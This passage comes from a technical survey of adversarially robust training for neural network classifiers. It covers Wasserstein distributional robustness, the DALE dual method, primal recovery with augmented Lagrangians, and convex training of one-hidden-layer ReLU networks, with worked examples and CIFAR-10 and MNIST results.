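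Applying the duality theorem directly to a test set avoids the error term. For cross-entropy, a misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, so a bound of 0.07 on the average loss means that the adversary can cause an error rate of at most about 10%. The theorem also applies to a single image. With squared distance as the cost, γε² + φ(x) is an upper bound on the loss anywhere within ε of x, so a value below log 2 certifies the image. In principle, this answers Wong and Kolter's objection that a distributional guarantee is hard to translate into one for a fixed radius. But it requires a proven bound on S, because a search that misses the maximum makes φ too low.

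### What the experiments found

The first test used points in the plane, labelled by their distance from the origin. Sinha and colleagues removed the points near the boundary, leaving a wide gap between the classes, and trained networks with two small hidden layers. About 70% of the points were in the inner class, so a robust classifier should move its boundary outwards into the gap. Transport training moved it further than ordinary training or training on single-step attacks. The boundary was evenly round with ELUs, a smooth alternative to ReLUs, but lopsided with ReLUs.

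On MNIST they trained a convolutional network with ELUs, setting γ to 0.04 times the average ℓ2 norm of an image, or about 0.37. For a fair comparison, they trained the other networks with a radius equal to the root-mean-square distance that the transport adversary had moved the images. All the networks had a clean error of 1% or less. Under PGD attacks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the transport-trained network had the lowest error, below that of the network trained with PGD.

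The objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, based on second derivatives computed at the images themselves. This check is only approximate, because the theorem requires a bound on the curvature everywhere the adversary might go. The plotted certificates are therefore good estimates, but not proofs like Wong and Kolter's.

With half that penalty, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images and the differences between methods narrowed. Sinha and colleagues also compared their network with networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks at a large radius. Their network did better on clean images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against large attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. They describe their method as just another heuristic against large attacks.

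Their last experiment trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. During training, the adversary perturbed the state that followed each action. Both the ordinary and the robust controller lasted almost all 400 steps under the original physics. The table shows average episode lengths over 1,000 trials after changes that made the task harder.

| Change | Ordinary training | Transport training |
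|---|---|---|
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

This is the paper's clearest gain, and it concerns a change in the environment, for which a distributional threat is a more natural model than a norm ball around each input. There was no comparison with other adversarial training methods because the radius would have had no clear equivalent.

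### ReLUs, curvature and small radii

ReLU networks have no finite S, just as they have no finite curvature bound in Singla and Feizi's method, so no penalty is large enough to guarantee a concave objective. Suppose the loss is max(0, z), the example is at −0.1, and the cost (z + 0.1)²/2 is multiplied by γ = 4. Gradient ascent stays at −0.1, where the slope and the objective are both 0, but at z = 0.15 the objective is 0.15 − 0.125 = 0.025. With γ = 100, the same problem still occurs for examples closer to the kink at zero. For instance, an example at −0.004 has a better point at 0.006. Sinha and colleagues also prove, building on a result by Katz and colleagues, that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard in general for ReLU networks.

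Averaging a loss over copies of the input with random noise added smooths out the kinks. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) combines this averaging with the transport dual. On CIFAR-10, its network had an attack error of 33.3%, compared with 49.9% for TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training. The same table lists 99.2% for PGD training, so at least that baseline seems badly matched to the test, and the comparison deserves some caution.

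Smooth networks have a finite S, but it may be enormous. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) note that upper bounds on how fast a network's output can change reach about 10⁶ for standard architectures such as AlexNet, and that curvature is generally no easier to bound. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss balances the gradient of the penalty, so if the cost is half the squared distance, the adversary moves the input by the length of the loss gradient divided by γ. With γ = 10⁶ and a gradient of length 1, the input moves by a millionth of a unit, so robust training is almost the same as ordinary training. Useful values of γ are far below the threshold, where the search is non-convex again.

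The concavity argument also fails for ℓ∞ costs. The squared ℓ∞ norm of (1, 0) doesn't change when the second coordinate changes slightly, so subtracting it adds no downward curvature in that direction. Sinha and colleagues offer a heuristic for this case, but it lacks the convergence guarantee.

### From transport budgets to norm balls

A transport budget limits the average transport cost, so the adversary can move some examples less and others further. Suppose four images lie at distances 0.3, 0.6, 1 and 2 from the decision boundary. A norm-ball adversary with ε = 0.5 can move only the first to the boundary, so the error is 25%. A transport adversary with the same root-mean-square distance has a budget of 0.25 per image in squared distance, or 1 in total. Moving the first two images to the boundary uses 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45, and the remaining 0.55 is enough to move 55% of the third image's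 probability there. The error is 2.55/4, or about 64%.

The dual gives the same answer. With γ = 1, the penalised losses are 0.91, 0.64, 0 and 0, so the bound is 0.25 + 0.3875 ≈ 0.64. The zero-one loss jumps at the boundary, but Blanchet and Murthy's theorem still applies as long as the loss takes the higher value there. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) restates this condition, which is called upper semicontinuity. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses this quantity, the share of probability that the adversary can move to misclassified inputs within the budget, as its main measure of robustness.

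The norm ball is an extreme case of the same family. The Wasserstein distance of order p averages the pth power of the distance moved and then takes the pth root. As p grows, the longest moves dominate, and at p = ∞ only the longest one counts, so a budget of ε limits each example separately. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) gives the dual for both cases. For finite p, the dual has a multiplier γ and the penalised loss. For p = ∞, the examples no longer share a budget, so the multiplier disappears and the dual is the average worst-case loss over balls of radius ε, which is the objective of standard adversarial training.

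The average perturbation never exceeds the largest one, so a finite-order adversary can do everything a norm-ball adversary with the same ε can do. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) notes that the finite-order threat is strictly stronger. A transport guarantee therefore bounds the average worst-case loss over norm balls, but norm-ball robustness does not imply a transport guarantee.

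For linear regression, the order-2 problem has an exact solution. Let R be the root-mean-square error on unperturbed data and w the weight vector. Mehrabi and colleagues use the dual to show that the worst mean squared error is

(R + ε‖w‖₂)².

The penalised loss of an example with error r is γr²/(γ − ‖w‖₂²), and the best penalty is γ = ‖w‖₂² + R‖w‖₂/ε. This penalty is above the concavity threshold, ‖w‖₂², however large ε is. So the small-radius restriction does not come from the transport formulation itself. It appears when the loss has several local maxima, or when the only available curvature bound is far above the true curvature.

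### Choosing γ during training

When γ is fixed, the budget depends on the network's weights and changes during training. To target a chosen ρ, one can train γ as well. The derivative of the dual bound with respect to γ is ρ minus the average transport cost of the adversary's moves, so a descent step raises γ when that cost is above ρ and lowers it when the cost is below ρ. In the one-dimensional example with ρ = 0.125, the cost is 0.5 at γ = 2, so γ should rise, and 0.005 at γ = 11, so γ should fall. The cost equals ρ at γ = 3. With a network, the update works only as well as the inner search, because a search that stops too early underestimates the cost.

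Other work changes the transport cost. If the cost is zero inside a ball and infinite outside it, φ becomes the usual worst-case loss. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* that PGD training and TRADES perturb each example independently. They introduce a transport cost under which the standard methods are special cases, then relax it to get distributional versions, which they found more robust than the originals.

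*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) starts from networks that are already robust in norm balls and fine-tunes them against an order-2 adversary to add distributional robustness without losing their existing robustness. Training for both at once would take much more computation, and the paper leaves it to future research.

### Softening the maximum

Regularised methods make the inner problem smooth without requiring a large γ. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, keep the norm ball but penalise the adversary for concentrating on a few perturbations. The penalty is a divergence between the adversary's distribution and the uniform distribution on the ball. With an entropic penalty of weight T, the dual replaces the worst-case loss with

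T · log( average over z in the ball of exp(L(θ, z, y)/T) ).

Suppose the loss is 1 on an eighth of the ball and 0 elsewhere. The formula gives 0.13 at T = 10, close to the average loss of 0.125. It gives 0.19 at T = 1, 0.79 at T = 0.1 and 0.98 at T = 0.01, but never exceeds the maximum loss of 1. Training on this formula therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as PGD training does, and gives no certificate.

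The method guarantees convergence at any radius. The training algorithm estimates the average from random points in the ball, and taking the logarithm of this estimate introduces a bias. Wang and colleagues correct most of the bias by combining many small samples with an occasional large one. For convex losses, the number of samples then grows roughly with the inverse square of the target accuracy, instead of the inverse cube. They report better results than common heuristics against moderately large perturbations.

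High dimension is a serious obstacle. If the dangerous region fills only 10⁻⁵⁰ of the ball, it has no visible effect on the exact formula until T falls below about 0.009, and random points would practically never land in it.

For small radii, the formula adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss. If T shrinks much faster than ε, the adversary is lightly regularised and the network trains against the worst perturbations. The penalty is then ε times the dual norm of the gradient, the same term that FGSM training approximates. If ε shrinks much faster than T, the adversary is heavily regularised and the network trains against typical perturbations, with a penalty of ε²/(2T) times the variance of the gradient's component along a random direction.

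Adding entropy to a finite-order transport distance gives the Sinkhorn distance, and its dual has a similar log-average form. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) trained logistic regression on CIFAR-10 this way. The model was about as accurate as an ordinarily trained one on clean images and more accurate under FGSM and PGD attacks. This is a mild test, because the worst margin of a linear classifier has a closed form. Wang's *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) works with the primal problem instead. Analyses of the dual methods often assume a bounded loss, but cross-entropy is unbounded, and the dual gives the worst-case distribution only indirectly. Wang's method computes that distribution along with the weights, so it can also supply scenarios for stress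 tests.

### Better searches below the threshold

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues accept that useful penalties make the search non-convex, and look for structure that a good adversary must have. If two examples of the same class could reduce the total squared distance by swapping destinations, the swap would lower the penalty without changing the average loss. With an optimal adversary, therefore, no such swap or longer cycle of exchanges can reduce the total. Running gradient ascent on each example independently can violate this condition. In their two-dimensional example, swapping the two destinations reduces the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0.

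They propose two remedies. The first, multi-start ascent, moves a whole batch at once and repeatedly reassigns each example to the destination in the batch that gives it the highest penalised loss. The second trains another network to move the examples. This network is built as the gradient of a convex function, which automatically rules out wasteful exchanges. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks.

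| Training | Clean error | Attack error (PGD) | Attack error (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.88% | 85.24% | 99.80% |
| PGD in a norm ball | 9.95% | 46.63% | 49.74% |
| Transport penalty, independent ascent | 9.92% | 47.59% | 51.14% |
| Sinkhorn | 10.00% | 46.88% | 50.39% |
| Transport penalty, multi-start ascent | 8.61% | 44.69% | 45.53% |
| Transport penalty, convex-function network | 8.59% | 41.89% | 42.29% |

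With independent ascent, the method of Sinha and colleagues does slightly worse than PGD training, and the Sinkhorn version is no better. When the penalty is too small for the theory to apply, replacing the ball with a penalty does not help by itself. The two new searches reduce both clean and attack error, but none of these networks has a certificate.

It is less clear that avoiding wasteful exchanges explains the gains. On CIFAR-10, independent ascent wasted an average squared distance of only about 0.0008, compared with 0.25 for the squared radius of the test attack. The method that wasted the most, another sampling-based one with an entropic penalty, had the third-lowest AutoAttack error of the eight methods tested. When images lie much further apart than the adversary moves them, no exchange can save any distance. The gains may come more from other differences in the new searches, such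 as sharing one smooth map across all examples.

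## Replacing the worst perturbation with a distribution

An entropic penalty smooths the adversary's problem by spreading its choice over many perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* also arrives at a distribution over perturbations, but by taking the dual of the worst-case loss. The dual variables form a probability density over the ball of allowed perturbations, so training can sample from that density instead of searching for the worst perturbation. Robey, Chamon and colleagues call the resulting algorithm dual adversarial learning, or DALE. Another dual variable controls how much clean accuracy the network may lose.

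### Infinitely many constraints

For one example, the worst-case loss is the smallest number t that no perturbation's loss exceeds:

minimise t subject to L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ t for every δ in the ball.

This is a semi-infinite programme, meaning that it has finitely many variables (here only t) but infinitely many constraints. Attach a price q(δ) ≥ 0 to each constraint and add them all up. Writing L(δ) for the loss at x + δ, the Lagrangian is

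t + ∫ q(δ)·(L(δ) − t) dδ = t·(1 − ∫ q(δ) dδ) + ∫ q(δ)·L(δ) dδ.

Since t can be any number, the minimum of the Lagrangian over t is minus infinity unless the multipliers integrate to 1. Because the multipliers are also non-negative, they then form a probability density, and the remaining term is the average loss under it. The dual problem is therefore to find the density with the highest average loss.

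By weak duality, the average loss under any density is at most the maximum loss. Unlike Wong and Kolter's dual, this dual therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as PGD does, and cannot certify robustness.

### When an optimal density exists

Robey, Chamon and colleagues claim that adversarial training is equivalent to training on the average loss under an optimal density. They add that this density is non-atomic, so no single perturbation has positive probability. They conclude that finding the worst perturbation is not essential.

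The two problems have the same optimal value if the loss is continuous, because a narrow enough density around the worst perturbation has an average loss as close to the maximum as we like. But a density gives any single point zero probability, so its average loss can equal the maximum only if the loss is at its highest over a region with positive volume. In general, no density is optimal, and a sequence of ever narrower densities approaches the maximum without reaching it.

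Suppose that δ is a single number between −1 and 1 and the loss is 1 + δ, so the maximum is 2.

| Density | Average loss | ∫ q² |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to the loss | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Proportional to the loss above 1 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Proportional to the loss above 1.9 | 1.97 | 13.3 |

The last column is the square of the density's L2 norm, which measures how concentrated the density is. This value grows without limit as the average approaches 2.

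The paper also gives a closed form for the optimal density:

q(δ) = max(0, L(δ) − s)/Z,

where s is a threshold and Z makes the density integrate to 1. The proof assumes that an optimal density exists and uses its squared L2 norm as a cap, c. When no optimal density exists, there is no such c. What the formula solves is a different problem, in which the adversary must keep ∫ q² at or below a cap chosen in advance. In the example, the best average under a cap of at least 2/3 is 2 − 4/(9c), which falls short of 2 for every finite c. So the cap works like the entropic penalty: it restricts the adversary, and the restricted problem has a well-defined solution.

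The right threshold s depends on the example and the weights, and is unknown in advance. Robey, Chamon and colleagues therefore set s to zero, which makes the density proportional to the loss. They acknowledge that this over-smooths the density.

The over-smoothing is severe in high dimensions. Under a density proportional to the loss, the average loss equals the uniform average plus the variance of the loss divided by that average. In the example this is 1 + 1/3. Suppose instead that δ has 3,072 coordinates, as a CIFAR-10 image does, and the loss is 1 plus their mean. The loss still ranges from 0 to 2, but random coordinates mostly cancel, so its variance is only 1/9,216 and its average under the loss-weighted density is 1.0001. Training on exact samples from this density would be almost the same as training on random noise.

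### A limit on the clean loss

Adversarial training usually raises clean error. The common remedy adds the clean loss to the objective with a fixed weight, but the user then has to guess which weight will give an acceptable result. DALE instead takes the acceptable clean loss, τ, as its input:

minimise the average worst-case loss subject to average clean loss ≤ τ.

A cross-entropy of τ = 0.8, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of about 45% for the true class. Giving the constraint a multiplier β leads to the dual problem

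max over β ≥ 0 of min over θ of [ average worst-case loss + β·(average clean loss − τ) ].

The best β is the rate at which the worst-case loss would fall if the user relaxed the limit. Training starts with β at zero.

1. Draw a batch and set δ to zero for each example.
2. Compute the gradient of log L(δ) with respect to δ, add random noise, and move every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction of the resulting sign. Project back onto the ball and repeat.
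3. Hold δ fixed and take a descent step on the weights, using the loss at x + δ plus β times the loss at x.
4. Replace β with max(0, β + step·(average clean loss − τ)).

Early in training, the clean loss is above τ, so β rises and the weight updates emphasize unperturbed images more. Once the clean loss falls below τ, β declines and the emphasis returns to robustness. With the step size of 0.001 used for CIFAR-10, a clean loss of 1.8 and a τ of 0.8 would raise β by 0.001 in one update.

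### How PGD appears as a limit

Step 2 is a version of Langevin Monte Carlo, which draws samples by combining gradient ascent on the logarithm of a density with random noise. Taking the logarithm turns the unknown normalising constant into an additive term, which does not affect the gradient. In the standard form, each update adds η times the gradient and normal noise multiplied by √(2ηT), where T is the temperature. If there are many small steps, the samples follow a density proportional to the loss raised to the power 1/T.

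At T = 1 this is the loss-weighted density. Lower temperatures concentrate it where the loss is higher. In the one-dimensional example, the average loss rises from 1.33 at T = 1 to 1.83 at T = 0.1 and 1.98 at T = 0.01. At T = 0 the noise disappears, and because the gradients of log L and L have the same signs, step 2 becomes an ordinary PGD step, or FGSM if there is only one step.

The experiments ran very close to this limit. Robey, Chamon and colleagues tried noise coefficients, √(2ηT), from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁶, and robustness began to deteriorate above 10⁻⁴, the value they used for CIFAR-10. If η were 2/255, as in their PGD baseline, the temperature would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the density would be proportional to the loss raised to a power of more than a million. This is only a rough estimate, because the sign step departs from standard Langevin sampling. Still, the sampler worked best with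 very little noise, which suggests that it succeeds by searching for high losses rather than by following the loss-weighted density.

### The duality gap

Neural networks make the constrained problem non-convex, so the outer dual can have a gap. Suppose only two networks are available and the limit is τ = 0.8.

| Network | Clean loss | Worst-case loss | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.4β |
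| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 + 0.4β |

Only A meets the limit, so the true optimum is 2.0. The dual takes the smaller of the two Lagrangians and maximises it over β, which gives 1.6 at β = 1 and leaves a gap of 0.4. If the loss is convex in the outputs, a third network with outputs halfway between those of A and B would close the gap, because its clean loss would be at most 0.8 and its worst-case loss at most 1.6.

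The theorem behind DALE assumes that such intermediate networks nearly exist. Its main conditions are as follows.

- The loss is bounded, convex in the network's outputs, and changes by at most C per unit of change in them.
- For any mixture of two networks' outputs, some single network matches it to within ω at every input.
- Some network has a clean loss below τ − Cω.
- For every choice of weights, the average clean and worst-case losses on the training set are within ζ of their true averages, with high probability.

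The value of the dual problem on the training data then differs from the true optimum by at most

Cω + (1 + β′)·ζ,

where β′ is the larger of two optimal multipliers, one for the training data and one for the true distribution with mixtures of networks allowed. With C = 1, ω = 0.02, ζ = 0.05 and β′ = 0.2, this is 0.08. The theorem also shows that, at the best β, at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian has a true clean loss of at most τ + ζ.

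This result is stronger than the usual one for a fixed weight, which covers only the weighted sum of the two losses. But several of its conditions may not hold in practice. Cross-entropy is unbounded and changes arbitrarily fast as the true class's probability approaches zero, and nobody has measured ω for a real network. The theorem also concerns the exact worst-case loss, whereas the algorithm uses whatever loss its noisy search finds.

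### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey, Chamon and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The attack errors below come from 20 steps of PGD. MART, like TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training that balances two loss terms.

| Training | Clean error | Attack error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.0% | 99.99% |
| PGD | 16.2% | 51.9% |
| TRADES | 19.3% | 50.4% |
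| MART | 21.1% | 50.2% |
| DALE, τ = 0.5 | 14.0% | 51.6% |
| DALE, τ = 0.8 | 15.0% | 49.9% |
| DALE, τ = 1.1 | 17.9% | 48.3% |
| DALE, β fixed at 0.1 | 13.6% | 50.5% |
| DALE, β fixed at 0.2 | 13.2% | 50.7% |
| DALE, β fixed at 1 | 15.5% | 54.2% |

With τ = 0.8, DALE had an accuracy of 85.0% on clean images and 50.1% under attack, compared with 83.8% and 48.1% for PGD training. However, another table in the paper lists DALE's clean accuracy at τ = 0.8 as 83.8%, the same as PGD's. The claim that DALE exceeds 85% clean and 50% adversarial accuracy at once does not depend on that entry, since the same table lists 85.3% and 50.3% for τ = 0.7.

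The runs with fixed β are weak evidence for Robey, Chamon and colleagues' conclusion that DALE's performance relies on updating β during training. Fixing β at 0.1 gave lower clean and attack errors than the adaptive version with τ = 0.5. The adaptive version reached lower attack errors at larger values of τ, but 0.1 was the smallest fixed β they tried, and a smaller one might have done the same. Raising the fixed β from 0.1 to 1 also increased the clean error, although putting more weight on clean images should reduce it, so these runs do not isolate the trade-off between clean and attack errors.

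The comparison with TRADES raises a related doubt. For CIFAR-10, DALE and TRADES both measured the effect of a perturbation with the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after it. The TRADES loss was the clean cross-entropy plus 6 times this divergence. Apart from an overall factor, this is DALE's loss with β fixed at 1/6. Yet the DALE runs with β at 0.1 and 0.2 had clean errors about six percentage points below that of TRADES, with almost the same attack error. Neither adaptive β nor a different loss can explain this gap. Other training settings probably account for much of it, although the length of training does not seem to matter, since the baselines performed almost identically with 120 and 200 epochs.

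DALE also needed fewer search steps than PGD training. With three steps and τ = 1, its clean error was 16.0% and its attack error 49.8%, both slightly lower than with ten steps of PGD training. But the two methods searched with different losses here too. At ten steps, an epoch took 423 seconds with DALE, 422 with TRADES and 288 with PGD training.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the differences were smaller. DALE with τ = 1 had a clean error of 0.9% and an attack error of 5.5%, compared with 1.1% and 6.0% for TRADES and 1.9% and 6.9% for PGD training.

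The limit τ does what it should at small values, as the next table shows for ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50.

| τ | ResNet-18, clean error | ResNet-18, attack error | ResNet-50, clean error | ResNet-50, attack error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0% | 98.5% | 6.2% | 83.3% |
| 0.3 | 11.3% | 68.8% | 9.9% | 75.2% |
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 51.6% | 13.5% | 57.4% |
| 0.6 | 14.4% | 51.0% | 13.9% | 48.0% |
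| 1.1 | 17.9% | 48.3% | 19.6% | 50.1% |

A strict limit leaves almost no robustness, and a looser one lowers attack error but raises clean error. For ResNet-50, however, raising the limit from 0.6 to 1.1 increased both errors. Relaxing a constraint can't raise the optimal worst-case loss, so the increase in attack error must come from imperfect optimisation, random variation between runs, or the difference between training loss and test error.

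### Stronger attacks

None of these networks has a certificate, and Robey, Chamon and colleagues attacked them only with FGSM and PGD. Later work by some of the same researchers did not include DALE, but it gives indirect evidence of how much a stronger attack might change the results. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the same radius and tested it with several attacks, including APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

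Under 10-step PGD, TRADES had a lower attack error (52.2%) than PGD training (53.3%). Under APGD, TRADES had the higher error, 56.7% against 55.6%. DALE trains on the same divergence as TRADES, and its two-point lead over PGD training is only slightly larger than the lead TRADES lost, so DALE's lead might also disappear under a stronger attack.

The same paper identifies a flaw in searching for high cross-entropy at all. Suppose there are ten classes and the adversary can produce either of two predictions:

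- The true class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The loss is 2.21, but the prediction is correct.
- The true class has probability 0.49 and one rival has 0.51. The loss is only 0.71, but the prediction is wrong.

An adversary that maximises cross-entropy picks the harmless prediction. A density that favours high losses also favours that prediction, so sampling from it does not avoid the problem.

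Robey, Latorre and colleagues go too far in arguing that this voids all guarantees for adversarial training, since a true worst-case loss below log 2 still rules out errors. The guarantee fails when the search is inexact or the worst-case loss stays high, as it usually does in practice.

The alternative gives the attack and the network different objectives. The attack, BETA, searches separately against each rival class for the input with the most negative margin, and keeps the one with the most negative margin overall. The network then trains on the cross-entropy at that input. With ten steps, the clean error was 14.6%, compared with 16.3% for PGD training, and the APGD errors were nearly equal, at 55.7% and 55.6% respectively.

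BETA's clearer gain came late in training. PGD-trained networks tend to lose robustness on test images if trained too long. With PGD training, the error under 10-step PGD rose from 53.3% at the best checkpoint to 60.1% at the last, but with BETA it rose only from 54.3% to 54.6%.

Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), makes a more modest claim about DALE's performance, describing it as similar to the best baselines and sometimes better. The thesis keeps the equivalence claim. It also develops probabilistic robustness, which replaces the maximum loss with the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a chosen share of perturbations. For the loss 1 + δ and a share of 10%, that value is 1.8.

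Unlike the maximum, this quantity is designed to ignore rare failures. The earlier one-dimensional margin, 1 − 30·max(0, x − 0.15) with ε = 0.2, is negative on about 4% of the ball. With a share of 5%, the input would therefore count as safe, although an adversary could still cause an error. Lowering the share makes trained networks more robust to adversarial perturbations but raises their clean error.

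### Recovering good weights from the dual

Even with no duality gap, finding the best β does not guarantee good weights. In the example with networks A and B, the Lagrangian's minimiser is B when β is below 1 and A when it is above 1. B violates the limit, so β rises until A becomes the minimiser. A is well within the limit, so β falls again, and training can alternate between the two networks indefinitely. At β = 1 both are minimisers, so minimising the Lagrangian can still give B, even though only A meets the limit.

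*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) describes this difficulty, known as primal recovery, as a fundamental limitation of duality. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) shows the oscillation in an experiment and warns that stopping at an arbitrary step may leave the constraints violated. A standard theoretical remedy is to pick a network from the training run at random for each prediction, but this requires storing and deploying many networks.

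*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the linear one. In its simplest form, with the linear term set to zero, it penalises a network for exceeding the limit but does not reward it for staying below. With a weight of 10 on the squared excess, B scores 1.2 + 10 × 0.4² = 2.8 and A still scores 2.0. A is now the minimiser and its score is the true optimum, so the gap has closed without any intermediate network.

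Boero and colleagues prove that this works in general under mild conditions, including continuity and a compactness condition on the nearly feasible weights. Stronger conditions guarantee that finite multipliers reach the optimum, but one of them, a twice-differentiable loss, excludes ReLU networks. The weights then approach feasibility and optimality as the multipliers converge, provided each minimisation over the weights is nearly exact, a requirement that is hard to meet for a deep network.

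Their experiment used fairness constraints on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, rather than adversarial perturbations. The multipliers oscillated less than with the ordinary Lagrangian, and the final network was slightly more accurate and met the constraints better. Flipping the recorded gender changed 1.5% of predictions, down from 7.6%. Randomising over the ordinary method's networks gave comparable results.

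*Learning Samples Importance* (2026) combines augmentation with a learned function that supplies the dual variables, much as predictor-verifier training does for layer multipliers. Its bound on the error in the recovered weights depends on the amount of data, how well the learned function can represent the best multipliers, and how closely a single network can match a mixture. Without augmentation, recovery relies on the curvature of the original objective, but augmentation lets it rely on the strength of the squared penalty instead.

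All these methods take the limit as given, and an unsuitable τ can make the constrained problem infeasible or leave the network with little robustness. Resilient constrained learning, which *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) summarises, lets training relax the limit in exchange for a penalty. If the penalty for relaxing it by r is (b/2)·r², the best relaxation is the multiplier divided by b. For DALE with limit τ = 0.5, multiplier β = 0.4 and b = 2, this rule would raise the limit to 0.7. The limit would loosen most where maintaining clean accuracy sacrifices the most robustness, although the user would still have to choose b.

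## Convex robust training of shallow networks and closed-form upper bounds

All the methods so far adjust the weights by gradient descent on a non-convex objective, so a poor result may come from a loose bound, a weak search or bad weights. Robust optimisation, which deals with uncertain data, is meant to reduce this ambiguity by using duality to solve the inner maximisation in closed form, leaving a single minimisation. For a linear classifier, this puts the ε‖w‖₁ penalty inside the loss and keeps the training problem convex.

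### One hidden layer as a convex programme

Pilanci and Ergen proved in 2020 that training a sufficiently wide ReLU network with one hidden layer is equivalent to solving a convex programme. Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021) extended the result to adversarial training in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*.

The reformulation groups hidden units by which training examples activate them. With n examples, a unit's activation pattern is a list of n zeros and ones, but not every list can occur. For three points on a line, only six of the eight lists are possible, because a unit with a bias is active either everywhere to the right of its kink or everywhere to the left.

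Within one pattern, the unit's output on each example is either zero or linear in its weights. Let dᵢₖ be 1 if pattern i is active on example k. Multiply each unit's input weights by the size of its output weight, then add up the units that share a pattern and a sign. This gives one vector vᵢ for the units that raise the output and one vector wᵢ for those that lower it. The network's output on example k is then xₖ·gₖ, where

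gₖ = Σᵢ dᵢₖ(vᵢ − wᵢ)

is the network's gradient at that example. The output is linear in the new variables, so any convex loss stays convex.

Weight decay also becomes convex. A unit with input weights u and output weight a contributes a penalty of (β/2)(‖u‖² + a²), and for a given product v, the split with the smallest penalty contributes β‖v‖₂. For example, if v has length 4, splitting it as 2 × 2 gives 4β, while 4 × 1 gives 8.5β. A linear constraint, (2dᵢₖ − 1)·xₖ·vᵢ ≥ 0 for every example, ensures that vᵢ produces pattern i, and the same constraint applies to wᵢ.

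### Adding the adversary

Now let the adversary move each xₖ by up to ε in the ℓ∞ norm. If no unit switches on or off inside the ball, the network is linear there, and the worst margin is the one for a linear classifier with weights gₖ. Bai and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), and labels yₖ = ±1, which gives

minimise the average over k of max(0, 1 − yₖxₖ·gₖ + ε‖gₖ‖₁) + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖₂ + ‖wᵢ‖₂).

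The formula fails if a unit does switch. In the earlier one-dimensional margin, 1 − 30·max(0, x − 0.15) with ε = 0.2, the gradient at the input is zero, so the formula would give a worst margin of 1 when the truth is −0.5. The programme therefore has to keep every pattern valid throughout every ball, and the dual norm turns this requirement into

(2dᵢₖ − 1)·xₖ·vᵢ ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁ for every i and k,

and likewise for wᵢ. With training inputs at 0 and 1 and ε = 0.2, a unit whose kink separates them must place it between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the network computes 5·max(0, x − 0.4) − 1 and the input at 1 has a positive label. The margin there is 2 and the gradient is 5, so the worst margin is 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the hinge loss is zero.

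The constraint forbids unstable units, in the sense used for the dual network, on the training data. The published version, *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues), explains that the inner maximisation is exact but the constraint limits the outer minimisation to fewer networks, so the programme gives an upper bound on the best possible adversarial training objective.

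The restriction can be severe. Suppose one example of the first class is at the origin and 40 of the second class are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with ε = 0.1. Neighbouring balls on the circle overlap, so no line can pass between them, and every permitted unit is active on all 41 examples or on none. The network is then linear on the data and cannot separate the centre from the circle, however wide it is. An unrestricted network with four hidden units and a bias can represent |x₁| + |x₂| − 0.5, which has the right sign throughout every ball. With only four examples on the circle, suitable kinks would fit between the balls, so extra training data can make the programme's solution worse.

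### Sampling the patterns

The number of activation patterns grows exponentially with the rank of the data matrix. For 600 images with 147 values each, the known upper bound is about 10¹⁵⁶. Bai and colleagues draw random weight vectors, record which examples activate each one, and solve the programme using only those patterns.

The robust version of the sampler also perturbs the examples at random, to pick up patterns that occur only on perturbed data. These extra patterns cannot help, because the constraint must also hold for the unperturbed examples, which forces their weights to zero.

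Duality explains why sampling patterns might work. The dual of the ordinary training programme has one variable per training example and one constraint for every possible hidden unit, so leaving out patterns means leaving out constraints. A general theorem gives the number of sampled constraints that makes it unlikely that one more would matter. Under the version in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022), about 12,000 patterns are enough with 600 examples to give 90% confidence that another random pattern has at most a 10% chance of lowering the loss.

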